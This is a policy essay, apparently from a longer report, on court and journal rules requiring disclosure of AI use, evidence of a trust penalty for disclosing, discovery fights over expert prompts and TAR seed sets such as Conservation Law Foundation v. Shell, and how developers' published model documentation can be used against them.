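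Because AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries, names no enforcer, a private party would probably have to sue under the state's general law against unfair business practices. Lawyers had used that law to extract settlements from small businesses over trivial violations, so in 2004 voters restricted it by requiring private plaintiffs to show that they had lost money or property. A missing summary is easy to spot, but few people could show that it caused them such a loss. Enforcement will therefore depend largely on whether public lawyers choose to bring cases, and a small developer with a vague summary faces little risk from private suits.

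## Does requiring people to say they used AI improve their work?

Judges have required statements about AI in court filings since 2023, which is long enough to show how such requirements work in the setting most like discovery.

The demands began with *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury suit against an airline in a federal court in New York. A lawyer for the passenger used ChatGPT for legal research, and the judge found that six decisions cited in the resulting brief appeared to be bogus. Such inventions are called hallucinations, and language models produce them because they are trained to write plausible text. The New York Times reported the story on 27 May 2023. Judge Starr issued the first order on AI in filings three days later, according to Grossman, Grimm and Brown (2023), in *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?*

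### Declaring AI use or checking the result

A judge can make lawyers declare that they used AI, certify that a person checked what they filed, or do both, which many judges want. The declaration covers how a lawyer produced the document, and the certificate is the lawyer's promise that its contents are accurate.

Starr's order was mainly about checking, since lawyers could satisfy it by certifying that a person would check anything AI drafted. A week later Judge Michael Baylson, in Philadelphia, told lawyers to disclose any use of AI and to certify every citation. Judge Gabriel Fuentes, in Chicago, wanted to know which tool they had used and how. Judge Stephen Vaden of the US Court of International Trade wanted them to identify each passage that a program had drafted. He was worried about leaks rather than accuracy, so he also made lawyers certify that their use of the program had not disclosed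 confidential business information.

National Law Review's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025) reports that hundreds of state and federal judges had issued orders or guidance on AI by November 2025. Some still require declarations. Under the Western District of Oklahoma's *Disclosure and Certification Requirements*, anyone who appears before Chief Judge Scott Palk must name any AI tool they used in the document. In Kansas, Shawnee County District Court's local rule *DCR 3.125 Pleadings Using Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* requires a notice to the court and the opponent on the first page.

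The superior court in Cherokee County, Georgia, joined them in October 2026 after problems with a murder case in another county near Atlanta. WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers* (2026) reports that a prosecutor in the case had used AI to draft briefs and a proposed order. The Georgia Supreme Court later found citations to nonexistent cases in the state's filings and in the trial court's own order. Lawyers in Cherokee County must now disclose any AI they use to prepare, draft or review a filing, and certify that their citations are accurate.

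Most of the newer rules that cover a whole state or appeals court focus on verifying what is filed. Florida's Supreme Court decided in June 2026 that lawyers and people representing themselves must certify that whatever they cite exists and is accurate (LaGrone, 2026, *Florida Supreme Court adopts new AI courtroom rules amid rampant misuse*). Connecticut's judges require filers to verify citations, legal authorities and evidence that generative AI produced, and can end a case over a violation (Law360, *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*).

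New York's court system published an AI guide for lawyers on 26 October 2026. Lawyers don't have to disclose that they used AI, but they should verify every citation, according to The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026). 何's *紐約州法院祭AI指引 律師提交文件須防「幻覺」* (2026) reports that the guide also advises them to keep a written record of their checks. That record stays in the lawyer's files unless someone has reason to ask for it.

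The most prominent new rule comes from the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, which approved it on 20 November 2026. No other federal appeals court has such a rule. From 1 January 2027, lawyers and people representing themselves must certify that a person has verified every authority and quotation they cite, according to *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026). To enforce the rule, the court can refuse to consider an argument, strike a document or dismiss the appeal.

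An opponent can also ask the Tenth Circuit for sanctions, and the court can make the offender pay the opponent's legal fees, according to RAPSI's *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026). That gives opponents a reason to look for errors and could lead them to exaggerate small ones, although the rule forbids filings meant to cause delay or needless expense.

The September draft of the rule applied only to documents prepared with AI, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026). Filing the certificate would therefore have revealed that the filer used AI. Requiring the same certificate from everyone would avoid this.

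In late 2023, the Fifth Circuit, in New Orleans, had already proposed that filers certify either that they had not drafted with generative AI or that a person had reviewed whatever it wrote. According to Texas Lawbook, the court could have struck a document that did not comply. It dropped the proposal in 2024 after lawyers objected that existing rules were enough.

Some critics thought the proposal was too weak. Gary Sasso of the law firm Carlton Fields called it "almost worse than no policy at all" in an email that Courthouse News (2024) published with the comments. He pointed out that a lawyer could have ChatGPT write an entire brief and then comply by having a junior colleague check the citations. Certifying that a brief was checked does not ensure that anyone thought hard about the argument.

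### The objections, and the judges' reply

Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, and Maura Grossman and Daniel Brown, who work in a computer science school, made the fullest case against these orders. They objected that many orders were vague, so it was unclear, for example, whether polishing a brief with Grammarly counted as using AI. Legal databases already used AI to interpret searches, but nobody worried that this would produce fake cases.

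Newer rules still have this problem. The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Rule 1.17 Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* defines generative AI as any AI that generates "content or data" in response to a prompt or query, which could include a search engine that summarizes its results. This broad definition matters less than it would under a rule requiring a declaration, because Oklahoma filers only have to verify the output. Cherokee County's rule covers AI that only reviews a filing, so a careful lawyer who asks a chatbot to look for mistakes must disclose it, while one who skips that check has nothing to disclose.

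Grossman, Grimm and Brown also feared that the orders would discourage lawyers from using tools that save clients money, and would put off people who can't afford a lawyer. A detailed declaration might expose work product, a lawyer's legally protected preparation for a case. Fuentes's order, for example, required lawyers to describe how they had used the tool. To what extent an opponent could then demand the prompts themselves is a separate question.

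Inconsistent rules add to the burden. A lawyer with cases before five judges may have to learn five rules, and completing the certificates can also be a nuisance. For example, the District of Colorado's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* requires everyone who helped draft a filing to sign the certificate.

Critics' strongest objection was that the orders duplicated existing duties. Under Rule 11 of the federal civil rules, anyone who signs a court paper already certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. Judges can sanction those who violate the rule. Lawyers also have ethical duties to be competent and not to mislead a court.

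The Tenth Circuit was willing to dismiss an appeal for misuse of generative AI without a special rule. In *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025), eleven months before the court adopted its AI rule, the judges rejected an employment discrimination appeal and added that they would also have dismissed it as a sanction for misusing generative AI.

The court's clerk, Christopher Wolpert, replied that people keep breaking the existing duty when they use AI, according to InternetUA. A specific certificate might remind filers to check when it matters. That argument is more persuasive for someone like Rashonna Moore, who had no lawyer and may never have read the rules, than for a lawyer who signs court papers every week. A lawyer who already signs one certificate without checking could easily do the same with another.

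The two sides agree on more than they appear to. Grossman, Grimm and Brown accepted that courts could adopt consistent rules after public comment, warn people about the risks, and even require people without lawyers to disclose help from AI. The Tenth Circuit took public comments, though it received only a few. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about whether lawyers should have to disclose their use of AI, or whether it is enough to hold them responsible for errors.

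A declaration rule can also punish accurate work. Under Starr's order, the court would strike any filing from a party who had not filed the certificate, even if every citation was correct. Rule 11 is more lenient about a missing signature, which the filer can promptly correct. An opponent who spots a missing AI certificate can easily start a dispute that has nothing to do with the merits of the case.

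### Did the rules reduce false citations?

No published study appears to have measured whether AI disclosure orders reduce false citations. Damien Charlotin, a data consultant who tracks court cases worldwide involving hallucinated citations, found fewer of them in 2026 than the year before, according to Henderson. Charlotin credits greater awareness and better models. Disclosure orders may have raised awareness, but so did news coverage and fines. Since models improved everywhere at once, a fall in the total can't show whether courts with orders did better than courts without them.

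Researchers could test this by comparing false citations in filings before judges in the same district who do and don't have an AI order. Federal districts usually assign cases to judges at random, and often only some judges in a district have an order, so the comparison would separate the effect of the orders from the effect of better models. It would also help to separate orders that require a declaration from those that require only checking. The researchers would have to check the citations themselves, because a judge who issues an order may also look harder for mistakes and find more.

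A certificate that covers only case law can also miss other fabrications. In September 2026, New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer over a murder appeal in which ChatGPT had made up police testimony, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Looking up every cited decision would not have caught the fake testimony. However, Baylson's order covered citations to the case record, and Connecticut's rule covers evidence.

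Some judges now check filings regardless of what lawyers declare. Willie Epps, a federal judge in Missouri, told a conference that he and his staff read submissions "with a critical eye, even from the top law firms" (Pemberton, 2026, *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology*). A judge who distrusts every citation gains little from learning which lawyers used AI. A declaration would be more useful to a judge with time to check only a few filings, provided the lawyers who make mistakes with AI disclose that they used it.

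### What people lose by admitting it

Outside the courts, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona tested how disclosing AI use affects trust, in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants (*The Transparency Dilemma*, 2025). Participants typically read about someone doing a task, such as a professor grading work or a designer producing images. Some also learned that the person had disclosed using AI. All participants then rated how much they trusted the person.

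Participants consistently trusted people who disclosed AI use less than people who disclosed nothing. Students trusted a professor who disclosed using AI for grading 16% less, investors trusted a company that disclosed using it in advertisements 18% less, and clients trusted a graphic designer who disclosed using it 20% less. Rewording the disclosure did not eliminate the loss of trust, and whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory made no difference. The loss was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

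Schilke and Reimann argue that trust dropped because using AI seemed less legitimate, a departure from how people expect the work to be done. For lawmakers, the most important finding is that trust dropped just as much when disclosure was mandatory, even though readers might have been expected to ignore a statement that everyone has to make.

Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll of Duke University found a similar penalty in four experiments with about 4,400 participants, published in 2025 as *Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI*. Participants judged employees who got help from AI lazier and less competent than those who got help from other sources. They also expected others to judge them that way for using AI, and were less willing to tell a manager about using an AI tool than about using an ordinary one.

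In one of these experiments, participants acted as managers and chose whom to hire. Those who rarely used AI were less likely to pick a candidate who used it often, while those who used it regularly preferred such candidates. The researchers also found that the penalty could disappear when AI was clearly useful for the task. These findings suggest that the penalty will shrink as more people use AI, although Schilke and Reimann's results suggest that familiarity alone may not remove it.

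These experiments measured reactions to short descriptions of strangers. A client who has worked with the same accountant for ten years might react differently. We also can't tell from these experiments whether the loss of trust was unfair. If AI makes a certain kind of work less reliable, readers should trust it less, and disclosure gives them useful information. But anyone who discloses loses trust, including someone who checked every line.

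### Why so few people comply

A worker who expects to lose trust by disclosing AI use has an obvious alternative. Schilke and Reimann found that people lost even more trust when someone else exposed them, so concealment is a gamble. Let D be the trust a person loses by disclosing, E the larger amount lost if someone exposes them, and q the chance of exposure. A person who cares only about trust will conceal whenever

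q × E < D

If being caught hiding AI use harms a writer twice as much as disclosing it, hiding it does less harm on average as long as the chance of being caught is below one half. For AI-assisted text, the chance is usually much lower.

Many employees hide their use of AI. Nicole Gillespie, Steven Lockey and colleagues surveyed 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and KPMG in 2025. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports that 57% of employees said they did this and presented AI output as their own. People may understate such behavior even in an anonymous survey.

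Yongyuan He and Yi Bu, in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-Assisted Academic Writing* (2025), examined 5,114 journals and found that 70% had adopted AI policies, most of which required disclosure. AI-assisted writing grew about as fast in journals with policies as in those without. In a sample of 75,000 papers published since 2023, only 76 disclosed AI use, or about one in a thousand.

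That figure understates compliance, because many of the 75,000 papers involved no AI. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues estimated in *Science Advances* in 2025 that language models had helped write at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024. They looked for words, such as "delves", that suddenly became much more common after ChatGPT appeared. If the same share applied to He and Bu's sample, about 10,000 papers would have involved AI, and fewer than 1% of those would have disclosed it. Some authors who didn't disclose AI use broke no rule, since many journals exempt help with grammar and style.

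The American Association for Cancer Research reported in 2025 that a detection program had found AI-generated text in 23% of the abstracts submitted to its journals in 2024. Fewer than a quarter of the people who submitted those abstracts had disclosed using AI, although the association required it. These figures depend on the detector's accuracy, but an error rate high enough to explain the gap between detected and disclosed use seems unlikely.

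Together, these studies suggest that when a disclosure rule is barely enforced, only a minority of AI users disclose. Those who do are probably the most scrupulous, and they bear a loss of trust that their less honest colleagues avoid. Readers who see no disclosure may then wrongly conclude that nobody used AI.

### Accusing someone of hiding AI use

A rule against undisclosed AI use gives opponents an accusation that is very easy to make and hard to refute. If a lawyer says that a brief cites a fake case, anyone can look the case up, and an innocent filer can settle the matter by producing the decision. An accusation of secret AI use can't be checked that way. To answer it, the filer might have to search for old drafts, reveal how the brief was written or testify about a colleague's working habits.

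In May 2023 an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce pasted students' essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. ChatGPT can't reliably answer that question, but the instructor withheld grades based on its replies. At least one student cleared their name with a document's time-stamped history. A student who had written the essay in one sitting, or on paper, would have had less evidence.

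Detection software is a better basis for an accusation than a chatbot's guess, but it can also be wrong. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in July 2023 for low accuracy. That year, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers wrote for an English exam. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61% of the essays as AI-generated, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one. The same detectors classified essays by American eighth-graders almost perfectly. The detectors were more likely to flag predictable wording, and people writing in a second language tend to use simpler, more predictable vocabulary.

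Newer detectors are much more accurate than those of 2023, so the 61% figure doesn't describe current software. But even a good detector produces many false accusations when few people break the rule. Suppose 50 of 1,000 briefs contain undisclosed AI text, and a detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will correctly flag 40 briefs and wrongly flag about 48. An opponent who acts on every flag will be wrong more than half the time.

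Stronger penalties don't solve this. They would make concealment riskier, but they would also make accusations more frightening to innocent people, and so more useful to opponents looking for leverage. Under Vaden's order, even a lawyer who honestly discloses AI use can face a dispute, because any party may then file a motion for whatever relief it thinks the facts justify.

The best-known court sanctions so far have punished invented material, as in *Mata*, the Georgia murder case and the New Mexico appeal. Courts don't count motions about missing declarations, so it is unclear how often lawyers use them as a tactic. The surveys of discovery suggest that such disputes will be rare in ordinary cases, and the lack of prominent examples is weak evidence for this. Lawyers may also threaten such motions in negotiations that leave no public record.

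### What a declaration is good for

The best argument for disclosure is that readers may have a right to know how someone produced a document they rely on, whether or not disclosure improves the work. They may want to know this for the same reason they may want to know who paid for a study. A patient reading advice from a clinic, or a defendant reading a prosecutor's brief, might reasonably treat the text differently after learning that AI wrote the first draft. The experiments show that people care about this, and keeping the information from them because it would lower their trust would be paternalistic.

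Vaden's concern about secrecy is also a good reason for a narrow declaration. A company whose trade secrets are in a court file has an interest in knowing whether opposing lawyers have put those secrets into a public chatbot, and checking the brief for accuracy would not reveal that.

If every author disclosed AI use honestly, editors could also compare error rates in papers with and without it and learn which uses cause trouble. But compliance in journals has been low, so the comparison would mostly describe unusually candid authors. Anonymous surveys avoid this problem because respondents lose nothing by answering truthfully, and statistical estimates like Kobak and colleagues' avoid it because they don't rely on disclosure. A detector with known error rates can also estimate how many papers in a large group used AI, even if it is too unreliable to accuse any single author.

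## Does disclosing AI use expose the prompts and methods behind it?

When people disclose that they used AI, their opponents may then ask how they used it. Courts first dealt with that question a decade before ChatGPT, when lawyers began using software to sort documents in discovery. Courts now face it over prompts, the instructions people type into language models.

### Why opponents wanted the training documents

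A company in a large lawsuit may have to search millions of emails. The traditional method is to pick keywords and have junior staff read the results. With technology-assisted review (TAR), a lawyer instead trains software to recognize relevant documents. Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, explained the steps in a pretrial ruling in the discrimination case *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al* (2012). It was apparently the first ruling to approve the method.

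A senior lawyer marks each document in a sample, called the seed set, as relevant or irrelevant. The software finds features that separate the two groups and predicts how the lawyer would mark other documents. The lawyer marks more samples until the predictions mostly match, usually after a few thousand documents. The software then scores the rest, and lawyers can skip the documents with the lowest scores. In Peck's illustration, documents scoring above 50 out of 100 make up 20% of the collection but include 97% of the relevant ones.

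Opponents wanted to see the training documents because a mistake there can spread. In *Da Silva Moore*, five women accused the advertising group Publicis and its public relations subsidiary, MSL, of holding women back, for example by giving men more contact with clients. Suppose an MSL lawyer had marked an email about who would meet a client as irrelevant while training the software. A paralegal making the same mistake in a manual review would have missed one email, but software trained on that label might have scored every similar email too low for anyone to read.

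Peck told MSL that if it used the software, it would have to give the women its seed set, including the documents it had marked irrelevant. MSL agreed to show them everything its lawyers read while training the software on about three million documents, except privileged documents such as confidential legal advice. This included two random samples of 2,399 documents each, one for training and one to check what the software had rejected, and at least 500 documents in each of seven training rounds.

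Peck refused to let MSL decide in advance to review only the 40,000 highest-scoring documents, which it expected to do for $200,000. He said the cutoff had to depend on how many relevant documents it would miss. The two sides had already agreed that MSL could use the software and were arguing about how, though some blogs reported that he had forced them to use it. A district judge upheld his orders that April, according to *District Court Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding*.

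### Testing the results instead

When Peck (2015) returned to the subject in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A. et al*, courts routinely let parties use TAR on their own documents, but judges still disagreed about whether those parties had to reveal their seed sets. One judge had given the other side full access to the seed set, except for privileged documents. Another, in a case about Biomet hip implants, found no authority to require disclosure, though he urged the company to reconsider.

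Seed sets sometimes contained errors. In January 2015, the parties in a lawsuit between Bridgestone and IBM told the judge that some documents marked irrelevant were in fact relevant.

Peck nevertheless thought there were other ways to check a search. Opponents can look for gaps in what they receive, and the searching side can test a random sample of the documents the software rejected. Software that uses "continuous active learning" keeps learning as the lawyers work, so its starting sample matters much less. Maura Grossman, who later criticized court orders on AI disclosure, and Gordon Cormack had already warned that seeing the training documents gives an opponent "false comfort".

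The two mining companies in *Rio Tinto* agreed on a formula for the size of such samples. To estimate what share of N documents is relevant, within a margin E and with 95% confidence, a lawyer needs to read n documents:

n = 1.96² × N × P(1 − P) / [E² × (N − 1) + 1.96² × P(1 − P)]

P is the expected share of relevant documents. Lawyers who can't estimate it use 50%, which gives the largest sample. For a margin of error of two percentage points, a collection of one million documents needs a sample of 2,395, and a collection of three million needs 2,399. At MSL's estimate of $5 per document, either sample would cost about $12,000, so testing a much larger archive costs almost nothing extra.

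Suppose the software selects 100,000 documents from a million, and lawyers find that 36,000 of those are relevant. They then read 2,400 of the 900,000 rejected documents and find that 24, or 1%, are relevant. The software has therefore missed about 9,000, and its recall, the share of all relevant documents that it found, is 36,000 out of 45,000, or 80%. Because the sample is limited, the true figure could plausibly be from 74% to 87%.

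An opponent can argue about whether 80% is good enough without seeing any training documents. But the test still relies on the searching side to judge the sample honestly. Rio Tinto and Vale reduced that reliance by agreeing to show each other their training documents as well, with five or ten business days to dispute how the other side had marked them. Peck approved their protocol but noted he had not ordered it.

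Peck also objected to holding technology-assisted review (TAR) to a higher standard than keywords or manual review. If using the software led to expensive disputes, people would avoid it even when it worked better. Lawyers rarely had to explain a manual review in such detail. He quoted a 2014 US Tax Court opinion, which observed that courts would not normally tell a party whether a paralegal or a senior lawyer should read its documents.

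The software drew extra scrutiny partly because it was new and partly because it left better records. Nobody writes down why a paralegal passed over an email, but training the software produces a set of labelled examples that an opponent can ask for. Lawyers who used it therefore faced more questions, although Peck thought the software usually worked better than manual review.

The next case suggests that his worry was justified. Pauline Hyles, who was suing New York City, wanted the city to use TAR instead of keywords. The city refused because of the cost and because it doubted the two sides could agree on a seed set, according to Seyfarth's *Judge Peck Won't Force Use of TAR* (2016).

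Peck (2016), in *Hyles v. City of New York et al*, wrote that he would have liked the city to use technology-assisted review software but would not force it to. He followed a principle from The Sedona Conference, a legal research group, that the party holding the documents is best placed to choose how to search them. He added that the city might have to redo its search if Hyles later showed that the first search had missed documents, according to *A Responding Party Cannot be Forced to Use Technology Assisted Review* (2016).

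Judges never fully resolved whether parties must reveal their training documents. Parties could avoid the question by agreeing on a protocol, as Rio Tinto and Vale did, or by testing for documents the search had missed.

### Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell

The first federal ruling on an expert witness's prompts came in a lawsuit about a fuel terminal in New Haven, Connecticut. The Conservation Law Foundation (CLF), an environmental group, sued Shell and related companies in 2021, claiming they had not prepared the terminal for rising seas and stronger storms. CLF hired Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, to testify about what Shell knew of those risks and when.

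Oreskes's research assistant, the computational scientist Alexander Kaurov, used OpenAI's models to narrow down the documents Shell had handed over in discovery. According to CLF, he did this on a private Microsoft cloud server. Oreskes testified that she had read every document the AI selected and that it wrote none of her report.

Oreskes disclosed the use of AI in her report, which CLF served in May 2025. The report also listed some of the search terms and their frequencies, according to Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness’s AI Prompts* (2026). Shell's lawyers wanted more detail. In August, CLF told them which model Oreskes had used and said it had no stored "experimental prompts". In September, Shell's lawyers questioned her under oath.

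That December, the defendants asked the court to impose sanctions and to order CLF to hand over prompts, outputs and related material, according to The Initial Report's *When an Expert Team Used AI to Search Case Documents* (2026). They also argued that giving confidential documents to an AI service might have violated a court order. The two sides settled that issue in April 2026 at a four-hour court-ordered meeting.

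On 18 May, Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ruled for the defendants on the prompts. Minerva26's *When Your Expert Uses AI* (2026) describes the three arguments he rejected.

CLF first argued that the rules did not entitle Shell to an expert's prompts. Farrish replied that opponents may examine an expert's methodology, and that Oreskes's methodology included how she had narrowed down Shell's documents.

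CLF's second argument relied on an August 2024 agreement in which the two sides promised not to demand drafts of expert reports or certain communications, including emails and notes. CLF argued that prompts were a kind of note. Farrish held that an agreement to withhold relevant evidence must be "quite clear", and this one did not mention AI.

Finally, CLF said it had nothing left to hand over, because Oreskes had used "search terms" rather than prompts and CLF had already disclosed those terms. A court normally accepts such a statement unless the other side has solid evidence against it. Farrish found that evidence in a sworn statement by Kaurov, who said he had used prompts interactively and had not kept a complete log of them.

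Farrish ordered CLF to disclose any prompts or queries, or to state formally after a diligent search that none existed. He did not find that CLF was hiding anything and imposed no sanctions, but he warned that it could face them if its statement proved untrue.

CLF asked District Judge Vernon Oliver to suspend and overturn the order. It argued that the order required it to disclose material that did not exist, according to E&E News' *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI*. It also said that experts have narrower disclosure duties than Farrish had assumed, and that the defendants had asked too late and had sent emails instead of formal discovery requests. Oliver suspended the order on 3 June while he considered the objections. The defendants opposed the delay, arguing that AI deserved no "special, unwritten discovery rules", according to eDiscovery Today's *Enviro Group Can’t Delay*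 (2026).

Oliver rejected every objection on 20 November and gave CLF until 18 December to comply, according to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026). He also went further than Farrish. Federal rules require an expert's report to state the basis for the expert's opinions, and Oliver held that this includes the prompts used to choose which documents the expert would read. On that reasoning, the report must include those prompts even if no opponent asks for them. The ruling does not bind other judges, but lawyers elsewhere will probably cite it.

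CLF may still have nothing to hand over. Kelly Twigger, Minerva26's chief executive, argued in June that CLF would have to ask Microsoft, which may keep prompts temporarily to monitor for abuse. If nobody kept the prompts, CLF could face a further dispute over whether it should have. The defendants were also asking Oliver at the time to exclude Oreskes's testimony, and missing records might help their case.

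### Fair scrutiny or a penalty for candor?

The defendants had a good reason to ask about the prompts. A prompt asking for documents that "discuss sea-level rise" might miss an engineer's memo about moving pumps to higher ground. Reading every document the model selected would not tell Oreskes what it had left out. Twigger adds that a language model interprets the meaning of an instruction, so its full wording matters, not just its keywords. She also points out that Kaurov could have changed the instructions after seeing each set of results.

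Prompts can also reveal what someone wanted the answer to be. In a Texas lawsuit over an explosion that killed three people, an expert working for the manufacturer 3M used ChatGPT for much of his report. His prompts asked it to show how 3M was "0% at fault" (Koebler 2026, *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*). The plaintiffs' lawyers claimed that ChatGPT had created more than 80% of the report (CBS News, *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*). Someone reading only the report could have suspected that he started with the conclusion, but the prompts were much stronger evidence.

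Critics of the Connecticut order can object that it treats a model differently from a human assistant. If Oreskes had emailed Kaurov asking him to read the documents himself and pick out the relevant ones, the agreement between the parties would probably have protected her email. Her team gave similar instructions to a model, and the court ordered CLF to disclose them. Mayer Brown warns that opponents could go on to demand complete chat logs and every discarded version of a prompt, even from experts who used AI only for preliminary sorting.

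The burden also fell on people who had been open about using AI. Oreskes disclosed it in her report, and Kaurov's own sworn statement provided the evidence Shell needed. Requiring evidence beyond suspicion protects people from baseless demands, but it gives less protection to those who describe their methods honestly. An expert who kept quiet about AI would have given Shell's lawyers less evidence, although they could still have asked the expert about it under oath.

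CLF prolonged the dispute by insisting that prompts differ from search terms after Kaurov himself had used the word "prompt". A saved log would have been easy to hand over and might have ended the dispute in 2025, so the demand looks more like fair scrutiny than weaponization. The precedent could still lead other experts to avoid AI or say less about how they used it, but it is too early to tell whether that is happening.

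### Prompts by lawyers and clients

Courts treat prompts differently depending on who wrote them and why. Arnold & Porter's *The Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege, and Discovery* (2026) reviews the main decisions.

Lawyers get the strongest protection. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a federal court in California held that prompts lawyers write as part of their litigation strategy reveal their thinking about the case and are therefore "opinion work product", which opponents can almost never obtain. Another ruling in the same district protected the prompts and outputs of lawyers investigating Anthropic for music publishers. A lawyer who discloses using AI in a brief is therefore much less likely than an expert to have to hand over the prompts.

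Documents that clients create with AI on their own may not be protected from disclosure. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a criminal defendant had used a public AI service to create 31 documents about his case. Judge Jed Rakoff held that prosecutors could have them. Attorney-client privilege did not apply because the service was not a lawyer and its privacy policy allowed the company to share what users typed with others, including the government. The documents were not work product because the defendant had not prepared them at his lawyers' direction and they did not reflect his lawyers' strategy.

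A week earlier, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan court had protected a woman representing herself in an employment discrimination case. The defendants demanded everything related to her use of AI to prepare the lawsuit, arguing that she had given up any protection for her material by typing it into an AI tool. The court disagreed because work product loses its protection only if someone discloses it to an adversary, or in a way likely to reach one, and AI programs are "tools, not persons".

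The demand in *Warner* looks more like weaponization than the one in Connecticut, because it covered all of the plaintiff's AI materials and would mainly have revealed how she was thinking about her case. But the defendants may sincerely have believed they were entitled to the material. The ruling prevented the demand from becoming an easy way to burden someone without a lawyer.

Companies that sue over AI can face questions about their own use of it. A New York magistrate judge ordered news publishers suing the AI company Cohere over its training data to hand over their newsroom policies on AI, according to Law360's *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies*. Producing those policies would take far less work than producing every prompt their journalists had written.

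Parties can prevent some of these disputes by agreeing on rules before anyone uses AI. Twigger advises naming prompts, outputs and model settings, because after the Connecticut ruling a general promise to protect "notes" may not cover them. In *Morgan v. V2X* (2026), a Colorado judge set conditions for using AI on confidential discovery material. The provider must promise not to train its models on the material and must delete it on request. The party using the service must keep written proof of those safeguards, so an opponent can check a contract instead of reading the prompts.

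### When questions about method help

Questions about method help most when the answer could change how much weight the result deserves and there is no easier way to check the result. Opponents can look up the citations in a brief, so they seldom need to know how a lawyer found them. They can test a document search by sampling the documents it rejected. An expert's opinion is harder to test because it depends on judgment, and a prompt that told the AI what to conclude is important evidence about that judgment.

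The case for demanding Oreskes's prompts is weaker than in the 3M lawsuit, because Shell already had all the documents she was choosing from. Even without the prompts, its lawyers could look for important documents she had missed and ask her about them at trial, though the prompts might help explain an omission.

Greenberg Traurig's *The New Litigation Metadata* recommends asking an opposing expert which AI tool and version they used, who ran it, what task and information it received, how they checked the results, and what records remain. An expert can answer these questions in an hour, and the answers show whether the full log is worth demanding.

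By the end of September 2025, Shell's lawyers had most of those answers. They spent the next 14 months seeking the exact prompts, and they may receive only a sworn statement that nobody kept them.

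## Can published model documentation be used against its authors, or made empty?

Shell had to fight for Oreskes's prompts, but an opponent can search a developer's published model cards, training-data summaries and safety frameworks for admissions and contradictions without sending a demand. Developers can protect themselves by publishing documents that contain little an opponent could use.

### When a company's accounts of a system differ

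Pao and colleagues, partners at the law firm Cooley, use the term "dual misrepresentation risk" for the danger of describing one system differently to different audiences. A single discrepancy can support one case under an AI law and another under securities, fraud or consumer law.

Suppose a developer publishes a transparency report on how it tracks incidents involving one family of models. If its chief executive later tells investors that the company tracks every significant incident in every product built on its models, the report becomes evidence that the statement was too broad.

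Cruise executives had called the company's cars both "fully driverless" and "Level 4". In the investors' lawsuit, the judge held that they could not sue over "fully driverless", because they would have taken it to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. But "Level 4" has a technical definition in an engineering standard, so the investors could measure the cars against it.

Pao and colleagues advise companies to use the same vocabulary everywhere. They also suggest plain, nontechnical language in public statements, because a court is less likely to test it against a definition. That advice is sensible for a company, but it encourages vagueness.

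Their warning about model documentation is still mostly a forecast. Cruise's regulatory record came from vehicle rules, not a law on AI models. They cite Cornerstone Research's count of 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, up from about 15 in 2024 and 7 in 2023, but the count covers AI claims of every kind.

Officials have already challenged a company over the kind of performance figures that model cards contain. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a system that summarizes patients' notes, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate. In September 2024 the company settled without paying a fine or admitting wrongdoing, and agreed to explain how it calculated such figures.

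Critics have also held a developer to its published safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, one of the nonprofits OpenAI had subpoenaed, accused the company of breaking SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as high-risk for cyberattacks, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI said it had complied, because those safeguards were meant for models that could also work on their own for long periods.

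The Midas Project had reason to resent OpenAI, but its complaint was about what OpenAI's framework promised, and SB 53 requires developers to publish frameworks so that the public can see those promises. The group could not sue over the framework because only the attorney general can. A developer worried about the next complaint could keep its promises more carefully or make fewer of them.

A competitor may have a stronger legal tool in the Lanham Act, a federal law that lets companies sue rivals over misleading advertising. In 2014 the Supreme Court allowed the juice maker POM Wonderful to sue Coca-Cola under it over the label of a pomegranate and blueberry drink, although a jury later sided with Coca-Cola. A developer might sue a rival over inflated test scores in a model card, but it would have to persuade a court that the card counts as advertising.

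### What copyright owners can learn

Copyright owners have already used a developer's documentation to build a lawsuit against it. In February 2023, Meta published a paper on its language model LLaMA that listed the training datasets by name and size. One was Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books. The people who compiled it had said openly that the books came from a pirate site. That July, the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelists Richard Kadrey and Christopher Golden sued Meta, and their complaint used the paper to trace their books to that site.

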